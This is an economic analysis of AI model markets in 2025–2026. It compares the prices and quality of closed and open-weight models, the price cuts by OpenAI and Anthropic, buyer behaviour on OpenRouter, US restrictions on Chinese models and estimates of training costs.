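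At higher prices, the closed labs' lead looks more secure. In August, Artificial Analysis rated Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 as similar in performance and cost per task. Since then, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol have offered higher quality at lower prices. Village's October figure predates the release of the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November and Amazon's Ergo in December. To win back part of the middle of the range, those models would have to match GPT-6.1 Sol's quality for less money, and Sol cost only about $3.30 per task on Google's Android tests. The earlier peaks suggest that the next recovery is more likely to come from a small, cheap model.

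### A thousandfold fall, or a tenfold one

All the prices in this comparison are changing quickly, which puts a published model at a disadvantage. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price per token for a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of 1,000 in about two years. Other estimates are lower or cover other levels of ability, and they are easier to compare as yearly rates.

| Source | What got cheaper | Fall | Equivalent fall per year |
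|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Tokens at GPT-4's level | 1,000-fold in 2 years | 32-fold |
| Stanford's AI Index | Tokens at GPT-3.5's level | 280-fold in 23 months | 19-fold |
| Village | A task at GPT-5's level | 79 cents to 2 cents in 15 months | about 19-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a fixed score | | 5- to 10-fold |

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports the Stanford figures, in which the price per million tokens fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* gives a steeper estimate, equivalent to about a 64-fold fall each year. Mozilla's estimate is the lowest, a sixtyfold fall over 45 months, or about threefold a year.

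Gundlach and colleagues explain why their rate is lower than many others. Price per token doesn't account for the extra tokens that newer reasoning models use on each question, and their data start in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually steep early fall. The rate also depends on the level of ability. On GPQA-Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The price of a new ability therefore tends to fall fastest soon after it appears.

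An open-weight model that has already been released benefits only from the part of this fall that comes from cheaper chips and better serving software. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods account for about a threefold fall each year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. At that pace, developers would need to release a new free model within months for free models to remain the cheapest way to do the same job. By contrast, the cost of running the best available model on the same benchmarks rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year, because the models grew larger and reasoned for longer.

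### Lower costs, thinner margins or a subsidy?

In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI described its July price cuts as savings passed on to customers. Besides the 20 percent cut in serving costs that Friar reported, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, on the company's forum, reports that better use of a small model to draft text for the large one made token generation over 15 percent more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the cost of a token falls by about 30 percent (0.8 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.70), much less than the 80 percent cut in Luna's price.

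Most of the cut must therefore have come from OpenAI's margin or from a subsidy. If Luna originally cost 29 cents to serve for every dollar OpenAI charged, the 30 percent saving would lower that to about 20 cents, and OpenAI would break even at the new price. OpenAI is selling Luna at a loss only if the original cost was higher than that. DeepSeek's accounts for its own service in 2025 imply a cost of about 15 cents in chip rent per dollar at list prices, so a margin large enough to absorb the cut is plausible, though OpenAI has not published Luna's costs.

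The way OpenAI distributed the cuts also suggests that it was responding to competitors. The savings came from software for serving models in general, but Terra's price fell by only 20 percent and Sol's did not change that day, as Axios reported in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The deepest cut went to Luna, the model that competed most directly with cheap Chinese ones. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task.

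Lower costs explain Anthropic's September price cut better. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing power to serve than Opus 5 and that its price reflects this. Headline prices fell by 20 percent and the price of cache reads by 60 percent, which a more efficient model could plausibly explain. A lab with a strong flagship model can also train cheaper models on the flagship's answers, which Village suggests is one reason closed labs' small models have become so good.

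The evidence for a subsidy is weaker, because GPT-6 Luna's prices are not clearly below DeepSeek's. Luna charges less for uncached input than DeepSeek's V4 Flash did at launch, $0.10 against $0.14 per million tokens, but almost twice as much for output and more than three times as much for cache reads. For the coding agent in the earlier example, a million tokens would cost 1.7 cents on Luna and 0.8 cents on V4 Flash. Luna's advantage in Village's comparison must therefore come from better work or fewer tokens. But DeepSeek may be selling cheaply to win customers, so its prices don't prove that Luna covers its costs.

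Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effect of competition on prices from that of technical progress. They assume that open-weight prices stay close to cost, so if closed models' prices fall faster, the difference suggests shrinking margins. Closed models' prices fell slightly faster between April 2024 and November 2025, but better methods contributed much more to the decline than competition did. The 2026 cut to Luna's price looks like a departure from that pattern, because it was far larger than the savings OpenAI reported.

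Before the cuts, some observers expected prices to rise. In May 2026, the investor Tunguz argued in *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (2026) that OpenAI had apparently subsidised its flagship for a while before raising the price again, and that the real cost of AI was increasing. Prices fell that summer instead, but a lab could reverse the cuts. According to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both need to convince investors that their businesses are sustainable before they go public. That gives them a reason not to sell at a loss for long, though a company preparing to go public may also accept losses to show faster growth.

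Hosts of free models can outlast the labs' low prices if those prices are subsidized. But if the labs have only given up part of a large margin, they can keep these prices for years, and the hosts will need better models to compete.

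## Why do buyers choose closed or open-weight models?

Village found almost no budget in October 2026 at which an open-weight model was the best buy. Yet from late October two models from DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, were the most used on OpenRouter for five weeks in a row, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). In 2025, by contrast, most buyers paid for closed models even though open-weight models with similar test scores were far cheaper.

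### The $24.8 billion puzzle

Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter's traffic from May to September 2025. Closed models took about 80 percent of the tokens and over 95 percent of the revenue, and cost about six times as much per token as open-weight models. The open-weight models that people used scored about 90 percent as high as the closed ones on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one September week, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on DeepSeek's, the most of any open-weight developer.

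Some buyers seemed to be paying more for a model that scored lower on some tests. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B scored 75 percent on GPQA and 52 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67 and 46 percent. Qwen cost $0.18 per million input tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2, but GPT-4.1 was still used far more.

Nagle and Yue estimated how much buyers would save by switching from closed models to open-weight models that scored higher and cost less. For each week from June to August, they moved all the tokens from each closed model that had such a replacement to the open-weight model and recalculated the bill. They did this with four benchmarks and three rules for picking the replacement (best score, lowest price, or best value). Customers had spent $49 million over the 14 weeks and would have saved between 57 and 80 percent, with a median of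 70.6 percent. Nagle and Yue applied the median to an estimate that companies spent $35.1 billion on model APIs in 2025, which gives a saving of $24.8 billion a year across the whole market. The spending estimate was extrapolated from a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies by the investment firm Menlo Ventures.

Buyers could save that much only if benchmarks capture what they want from a model. Claude Sonnet accounted for much of the spending that Nagle and Yue shifted to open models in their estimate, and nearly half of OpenRouter's tokens at the time went to programming. A model could easily be better at contest problems, which are short and have definite answers, but worse as a programming agent, which has to find its way around a large body of existing code. Nagle and Yue accept this, and treat the $24.8 billion as the value buyers put on everything that prices and scores leave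 out.

The estimate also assumes that OpenRouter's customers resemble other buyers, though OpenRouter handled only 0.3 to 1.06 percent of the market. Nagle and Yue argue that people who choose a service built for switching between models probably like open-weight models more than most buyers do, so the true underuse would be larger. Other parts of the method raise the estimate. Nagle and Yue calculated spending at full prices, without the discount for cached text, which overstates what users of coding agents paid. Some buyers could also have saved money by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model.

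Nagle and Yue also estimate that without open-weight models, the people who used them would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more in 2025. This leaves out any savings to customers of closed labs who pay less because a free alternative exists.

### How buyers react to price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the amount bought when the price rises by 1 percent. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of −0.55 by comparing prices and usage across models. This comparison understates the effect of price because better models cost more and also attract more use. When they compared hosts of the same open-weight model, which holds quality constant, they estimated −1.08, or −1.11 with further controls for each host and each day.

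At an elasticity of −1, a price cut leaves total spending unchanged. If demand is more elastic than that, cheaper AI increases total spending on AI, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. But a host that cuts its price takes some of its new customers from other hosts, so demand for AI as a whole must be less elastic than demand for one host. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that the paradox holds in the short run. Some of the response they measured may also come from OpenRouter's software, which automatically sends many requests to cheaper hosts, rather than from buyers' choices.

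Companies can find more new uses for cheaper models over a year than over a day. According to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), the number of paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold between early January and late November 2026, while the average price fell by 84 percent, from $0.88 to $0.14 per million tokens. Total spending rose 8.4-fold. Better agents and new customers would have raised usage even at constant prices, so these figures can't be used to calculate price elasticity. They do show that revenue can grow rapidly while prices fall steeply.

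These estimates all compare sellers of open-weight models, so they don't show how many customers Anthropic would lose if it raised its prices. Product launches give a better hint. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly fell. Most of the new model's users had apparently already been using Claude.

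Demirer and colleagues found a similar attachment in records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. In mid-2023 more than three quarters of firms there used a single model. By mid-2025 the share had fallen to just over half, but most firms with several models still used one for more than 90 percent of their work. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were mostly trying out the others. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so a firm that also bought Claude from Amazon would seem more loyal in these records than it was.

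### A smaller share of a much bigger market

OpenRouter's traffic changed considerably in the first half of 2026. Taboga estimated weekly tokens for the whole marketplace and for the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The second-to-last column shows the difference between the two, which covers open-weight models and smaller developers' closed models.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Four labs' closed models | Everything else | Four labs' share |
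|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The four labs' share fell from 62 to 23 percent in six months. Their volume nearly tripled, but all other volume grew almost sixteenfold. Few of the new tokens can have come from customers leaving closed models, because that would have reduced the labs' volume.

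Later counts show the same pattern. In the week of 7 September, Chinese models handled 61.2 trillion of OpenRouter's 127 trillion tokens and American models handled 21.8 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The rest probably went to models used too little to appear in the ranking. In the week to 22 November, six Chinese models among the nine most used handled 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens.

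Agents produced much of this growth. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that weekly traffic rose from 5.4 trillion tokens in early December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026, while the share sent by agents rose from 19 to 79 percent. The average agent request in October had about 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a person's, because agents resend a lot of cached text.

Token counts therefore exaggerate the importance of cheap, repetitive work. In November agents accounted for 79 percent of tokens but only 54 percent of spending, according to 凤凰网. Token counts also overstate open-weight models' share of revenue, which was about 4 percent in 2025, when they had a fifth of the tokens. If the four labs' tokens had still cost six times as much as the others in July 2026, the labs would have taken 64 percent of spending with 23 percent of tokens. A price ratio of at least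 3.4 would have given them more than half.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Even if customers had paid the average price for all 250 trillion tokens in that November week, they would have spent $35 million, or $1.8 billion over a year at that rate. That is about a twentieth of Nagle and Yue's estimate for the whole market in 2025. Demirer and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as mostly young companies and app developers. Large firms often sign contracts directly with a lab or a cloud provider, and the data don't include ChatGPT or Claude subscribers or firms that run free models on their own machines.

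The low prices help to explain why buyers on OpenRouter favour models that rank badly in Village's comparison. Open-weight models did win at most of the budgets too small for Village's main comparison, and an average price of 14 cents per million tokens suggests that much of the work on OpenRouter falls within those budgets.

### What the closed labs sell besides a model

Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose one model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and another 99.5 percent, and that any mistake ruins the job. They would succeed at a ten-step job 90 and 95 percent of the time, and at a hundred-step job 37 and 61 percent of the time. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, but the leading closed models seem to be better at that too, judging by their lead on Amazon's very long tasks.

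Taboga argues that customers buy a working service, and the model is only one part of it. The seller also provides the program that calls the model repeatedly and handles its failures, the tools the model can use, a search system for current information, the machines, and promises about security and support. A downloaded model file includes none of these. For example, an online shop that wants an assistant to answer questions about yesterday's orders has to connect the model to its order records.

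But other companies can supply the parts of a service that an open-weight model lacks. Cursor's Composer 2, a model for its coding tool, is a version of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Bundling helps a closed lab keep buyers who would otherwise have to assemble the service themselves, but it protects the lab less against a software company that builds one from free parts and sells it to everybody.

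Banks, hospitals and public authorities also want a supplier they can hold to account, with written terms for handling data, records an auditor can check, and someone to sue. Taboga points out that downloading a model doesn't provide a supplier to sign a contract with. A cloud provider that hosts the model can sign one, though, so the advantage belongs to established suppliers generally, some of which also sell open-weight models. Nagle and Yue add that choosing a well-known supplier is easier to defend inside a company.

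Switching models also costs money. A firm may have tuned its instructions to one model, connected that model to internal systems, set access rights and written tests around it. Suppose two engineers, each costing $25,000 a month, need three months to make the move, and the new model cuts the firm's AI bill by 70 percent. A firm that spends $10,000 a month on AI would need about 21 months to recover the $150,000, while one that spends $500,000 a month would need about two weeks. Kimi K3's price advantage over OpenAI lasted less than eleven weeks, so the smaller firm would be sensible not to switch.

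Firms that do switch tend to have large bills. Taboga cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, as evidence that switching costs slow customers' departure but don't prevent it. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed that February, which supports this view, at least for developers who can switch easily.

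### What a buyer gains from having the weights

A company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to anyone else. A Thomson Reuters spokesperson said the company runs a version of Alibaba's Qwen, "substantially retrained" to its own standards, entirely on its own infrastructure. Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service agent, said it runs the few Chinese models it uses only through approved American providers.

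Some buyers don't realise that they can keep their data private by running an open-weight model themselves. Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed an open-weight model would expose their data to competitors, or that foreign agents could intercept questions put to a foreign model on a firm's own machines. Worrying about interception is reasonable when using Moonshot's or DeepSeek's own services, since Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state intelligence wherever their servers are. The worry doesn't apply in the same way to a copy on the buyer's own machines, which sends nothing back to the developer. That copy could still contain flaws or biases from its training, so a buyer would have to test for them.

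Having the weights also protects a buyer from losing the model. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Fable 5 was back on sale by mid-July, but its customers had to do without it until then. Even in ordinary times, the lab decides when to retire a closed model and what to charge for it. A firm that has saved a copy of an open-weight model can keep running that exact version for years, and the results won't change unless the firm changes something.

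A firm can also train the model further on its own examples, as Harvey did for legal work. Lambert, in Interconnects, expects companies to keep such adapted models for a long time because the initial work is expensive. Switching costs would then protect open-weight models as well as closed labs.

Lambert also expects low, predictable prices to attract companies. This applies most to firms with their own machines, which pay the same rent however many tokens they use. Hosts change their prices more often than closed labs do, but customers can move to another host of the same model without rewriting their prompts. Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing it, values open-weight models partly because they help it bargain. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", given how much every company now spends on AI.

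Some open-weight models, including versions of Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, run on a phone or home computer. This suits software that has to work offline or serve many people without a charge for each answer. Nobody can count this use reliably, so the market figures above understate the share of open-weight models to some extent.

### Will programmers keep paying for the best model?

Lambert argues most confidently that demand for the best models will last. He says coding agents had become good enough by early 2026 that programmers could see their output rise, so they keep using agents despite their flaws. He argues that people whose work depends on a tool will pay more for the best one. He compares them to iPhone buyers, who could save money by buying an Android phone but would then have to put up with small annoyances. He thinks better performance is worth even more at work, and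 says he would pay $2,000 a month for the tools that existed then.

For a programmer whose time is worth $100 an hour, that price pays off if the best agent saves 20 more hours a month than a free alternative, or about an hour per working day. The best agent would probably save some programmers that much time in 2026, particularly on long tasks, but a shrinking gap between the agents could make such savings hard to achieve. Lambert replies that labs could then compete on speed or efficiency instead. He believes closed labs have an advantage on any of these measures because they design the model, the software around it and the machines together.

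In late 2025, programmers on OpenRouter chose more capable models than any other group of users, but they were willing to use models well below the best. The models they used averaged 0.51 on a scale where the strongest scored just over 0.7. Claude had been their favourite until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap closed model, and many switched to it. Customers of Cursor's Composer 2 also chose a tool based on an open-weight model, possibly without knowing it.

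But the customers Lambert considers most valuable to the labs may never appear in this data. He expects the labs to earn their high margins from subscriptions and to release their best models late, or less fully, through APIs, partly to stop rivals from copying them. If he is right, data from an API marketplace will increasingly cover only the most price-sensitive buyers. He also says demand is inflated for now because investors are subsidising tokens and many companies push agents on employees who get little out of them.

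Lambert thinks many businesses already want to move to open-weight models but find them too weak at unfamiliar tasks. He thinks open-weight developers should stop trying to match Claude and GPT on general benchmarks and make cheap models that do particular jobs well. Demirer and colleagues found that much of the demand is already for such work. The models used for translation, for example, had an average score of 0.32 and cost $0.17 per million input tokens. A better model is worth little to these users, so the leading labs can win them only on price.

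### Restrictions on Chinese models

Governments can also limit which models buyers may choose. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech Republic adopted a similar restriction for its state administration that July. In the United States, the proposed No Adversarial AI Act would, with some exceptions, stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies in countries it classes as adversaries. Taboga reports that Congress had not passed it by August 2026.

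In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a licence. Kimi K3 revived the question of restrictions in July 2026, when the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Officials also looked at milder measures, such as limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

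On 24 July Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, shared an open letter against restricting open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported that 25 companies had signed it, and hundreds more joined the version that Microsoft posted as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories want businesses to keep expensive models for "genuine frontier problems" and use efficient, specialised ones everywhere else. They argue that open weights let customers avoid being tied to one supplier, make companies compete at every level from chips to applications, and help defenders prepare for attacks. They admit that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but they oppose a ban.

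Forlini doubts that principle was the main motive. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, and firms like Replit want cheap models to build on. OpenAI signed too, a week after its employee Dean Ball had complained that open-weight models discourage investment. Forlini suggests OpenAI worried that the government would decide which models companies may sell, after having to work closely with officials before it could release GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, its signature is weak evidence of how much it fears free models.

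Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that a ban would protect American labs from competition without making anyone safer, because criminals would ignore it. He agreed that open weights give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", but disputed that they help defenders more than attackers. He called for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

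By November the administration was considering the milder step of requiring companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. AsiaOne describes this as an attempt to discourage their use without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. Two House committee chairmen had already written to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor about their use of Chinese AI. A government website had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

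Disclosure would do little harm to a company whose customers don't mind, and more to a consumer brand or a defence supplier. A full ban on Chinese models would matter far more, because seven Chinese developers account for 83 percent of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter. American buyers would still have open-weight models from Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and others, but in early December the best of these was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Without the Chinese models, American hosts would have fewer strong models to sell, and the closed labs would face less pressure on their prices in the largest market for AI.

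## What does it cost to train a model near the frontier?

New free models will keep appearing only if companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek can afford to train them. Estimates of the cost of one strong model range from under $6 million to $10 billion. The models differ in size, but much of the difference in cost comes from which costs people count.

Training has two main stages. Pretraining, a long run through enormous amounts of text, produces the base model. In reinforcement learning, that model attempts tasks such as coding problems, and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The final training run is the computing that produced the released model. Before that run, the company pays for experiments, trial runs that check whether a design works at scale, failed runs and models it never releases. It also pays for data and staff.

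### What DeepSeek's $5.576 million paid for

DeepSeek estimated that training V3, the base model for R1, cost $5.576 million. Taboga notes that this excludes earlier research and experiments. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek also assumed for serving customers, $5.576 million would rent 2,000 chips for 58 days, or about 2.8 million chip-hours.

The figure fits what DeepSeek published about the model. According to Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, V3 was trained on about 22 tokens for each of its 671 billion parameters, or 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for every parameter in use, and V3 uses only 37 billion at a time, so the total is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek's H800 chips can do at most 1.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the low precision it used, so the figure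 implies they averaged about 22 percent of their top speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent for this kind of work.

Reinforcement learning added little to the cost of training R1. A later peer-reviewed account put the computing cost of that stage at about $294,000, for a total of $5.87 million. Pretraining therefore made up 95 percent of the cost, in line with Epoch AI's estimate that pretraining once accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute.

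Taboga compares DeepSeek's figure with estimates from Stanford's AI Index, which put the cost of computing at $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. V3 cost less partly because its mixture-of-experts design cut the arithmetic per token about eighteenfold.

Many investors took the low figure as evidence about the whole industry's costs, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent between 24 and 27 January 2025. Taboga points out that most of the cost figures came from DeepSeek itself and that later analyses questioned them. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips over its history.

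Both figures can be right, because a company can own $500 million of chips and use some of them for two months at a cost of $5.6 million. The smaller figure is roughly what another lab would pay for computing if it repeated V3's training run using DeepSeek's published methods and got everything right the first time. DeepSeek also had to develop those methods, and researchers' wages alone could exceed the cost of the run. A hundred researchers at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $20 million a year.

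### Most of the money goes on experiments

Denain and Wu estimated how much of a developer's research computing goes into final runs. They took spending by Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, from the documents both filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimated the cost of each company's released models from the number of operations, chip speed and hourly rent, and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. In the table below, the last column is the product of the two middle ones.

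| Company | Research computing over a year | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The last column covers all the models each company released, so a single model cost less. The estimates are rough. For example, Denain and Wu put the cost of MiniMax's video generator Hailuo 02 between $5 million and $51 million.

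If DeepSeek divided its money as these companies did, the cost of V3's final run implies that it spent between $25 million and $58 million on research computing. The true figure was probably higher, because DeepSeek also released V2 in 2024 and would have run experiments for that model too. This is still far below OpenAI's $5 billion.

A follower should be able to skip many experiments because it can see which ideas worked for the leaders. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 percent if its video models are excluded, though Denain and Wu consider that a lower bound. Three companies are too few to be conclusive, but there is little sign in the data that followers avoid the cost of experimenting.

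Outsiders can only guess at the cost of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. Kimi K3 has 4.2 times as many parameters as V3. If Moonshot kept V3's proportions, it also trained K3 on 4.2 times as much text, which would take about 17 times as many operations. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, that comes to $97 million. The actual cost would be lower if K3 uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token than V3 does, and higher if Moonshot used more reinforcement learning. A $97 million run would take almost half of Z.ai's yearly research computing budget.

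### From $10 billion runs to 10^26 operations

In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that training a leading model cost about $100 million, that models already in development would cost about $1 billion, and that runs would reach $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Few developers of free models could have afforded runs at that price.

Anthropic's own models turned out to need much less. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with considerably fewer (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong user backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

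Under Denain and Wu's assumptions, this limit of 10^26 operations would cost between $120 million and $560 million. They assume that an H800 has a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second at ordinary precision, runs at 15 to 35 percent of that speed in practice, and rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. Newer chips would lower the cost, while reinforcement learning would raise it because it uses chips less efficiently. Most Claude models of 2026 therefore probably cost at most about a tenth of Amodei's lowest projection.

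The largest Claude models may be exceptions. Vladimir_Nesov, an outsider replying to backslashN, guesses that training Mythos and Fable took more than 10^26 operations, perhaps 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5, and that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10^27. At the same rates, that run would cost between $1.8 billion and $8.4 billion, so Amodei's projection could come true a year or so late. Anthropic has delayed the run by at least six weeks to work on safety.

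Amodei was more accurate about total spending. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Less than a third of that went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to research. A $560 million training run would have been about 6 percent of the bill. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI put the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

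Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains in ability to better methods. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, reports his view that a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in one run. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Some of it also goes into models that customers don't see, such as one Anthropic had in November that was stronger than Fable 5.2, the best it was selling.

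Kaplan's data come from one lab that may be unusual. IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures.

Meta spent an estimated $170 million training Llama 3.1 405B and gave it away, so a large company can afford to spend a few hundred million dollars on a free model. But if a leading lab's advantage comes mainly from secret methods, a rival can't close the gap just by renting as many chips. It has to rediscover the methods or learn them from someone else.

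### What a four-month delay saves

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast methods improve. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability and assumed that a model's ability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

Here *k* is how much ability increases with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in one generation share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

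A follower that trains a model four months after the leader, using all the methods discovered in the meantime, needs 6^(−4/12) of the leader's compute, or 55 percent. If the leader's run cost $300 million, the follower can match its model for about $165 million. The leader pays the extra $135 million to have the best model for four months. Whether that is a good deal depends on how many of its customers need the best model and would not have waited for it.

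The saving depends on how much the follower learns. A follower that learns methods worth half of the progress, so that its efficiency improves by a factor of the square root of six (about 2.4) each year, needs 74 percent of the leader's compute, while one that learns nothing new needs as much compute as the leader.

The sixfold rate is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues' results range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement, which would put the follower's share between 100 and 27 percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*, which was much lower for Llama 3.1 than for the two earlier generations. Ho and colleagues also had too little data to test whether methods improve at the same rate for small and large runs.

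This saving applies to the final training run. It doesn't measure how much a follower saves on experiments, which are the larger part of the cost, or how much it has to spend to learn the leader's methods. The leader can also use the new methods. Four months later, it can train an equally capable model for less, as OpenAI seems to do with its smaller models, or spend the same amount on a better one.

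### Spreading a billion dollars over tokens

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on research and training for one model. If customers use 10^15 tokens before a better model replaces it, each million tokens has to bring in $1 above the cost of serving them. With 10^16 tokens, that falls to $0.10.

For the online shop's 2,500-token email reply, a developer would have to recover 0.25 cents per reply at the smaller volume and 0.025 cents at the larger. A reply from GPT-6 Luna sold for 0.045 cents in total. A developer with the smaller volume therefore couldn't recover its costs in that part of the market, but it could on work that sells for several dollars per million tokens.

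OpenRouter's customers used about 250 trillion tokens a week in late November 2026, so 10^15 tokens is four weeks of the whole marketplace's traffic and 10^16 is forty weeks. Moonshot replaced K3 after about three months. A developer would need about three times OpenRouter's total traffic to sell 10^16 tokens in that time. The leading labs sell most of their tokens elsewhere and can reach such volumes more easily than a developer that depends on marketplaces. Research also carries over from one model to the next, so a developer doesn't have to recover all its research spending before replacing the model.

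A leader can sell enough tokens to outweigh a follower's saving on training. Suppose the saving applied to the whole $1 billion, so that the follower spent $550 million. If the follower sold 10^15 tokens, it would need $0.55 per million to recover that spending. A leader that spent the full $1 billion and sold ten times as many tokens would need $0.10 per million. The follower would have to sell 5.5 × 10^15 tokens to match that figure.

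Publishing the weights makes this harder. If customers use 10^16 tokens of the follower's model but buy nine tenths of them from other hosts, the follower can still spread its costs over only 10^15 tokens. It can't make up the difference by charging more, because the other hosts have no training to pay for and can charge less.

DeepSeek's training cost per token depends heavily on whether research computing is included. Its service handled 776 billion tokens on the day for which it published data, or about 71 trillion over three months at that rate. Spread over those three months, the $5.87 million spent on the final runs of V3 and R1 would add $0.08 per million tokens, while $58 million, the top of the range for research computing implied by Denain and Wu's shares, would add $0.82. Even if DeepSeek had charged R1's list prices for everything, it would have taken in only $0.72 per million.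 So DeepSeek could quickly earn back the cost of the final runs, but might not have earned back the cost of the research behind them.

### Do larger runs still pay?

Grogan argues that the returns to larger training runs have been falling for years. GPT-4 cost an estimated ten times more than GPT-3 to train, or higher, but scored only 15 to 20 percentage points better on common tests, a smaller gain than the previous generation made. Then R1 matched OpenAI's o1 for under $6 million, about a thousandth of what Amodei had projected for runs in 2025 and 2026. Grogan concludes that spending on pretraining no longer protects a lab from competitors.

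The test scores are weak evidence. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-4 raised the score from about 70 percent to 86.4 percent, cutting errors by more than half. A model that already answers most questions correctly can't gain another 40 points. The comparison with R1 is also unfair because it sets the cost of only the final training run, for a model that matched an existing rival, against a forecast for more capable models that nobody had yet built.

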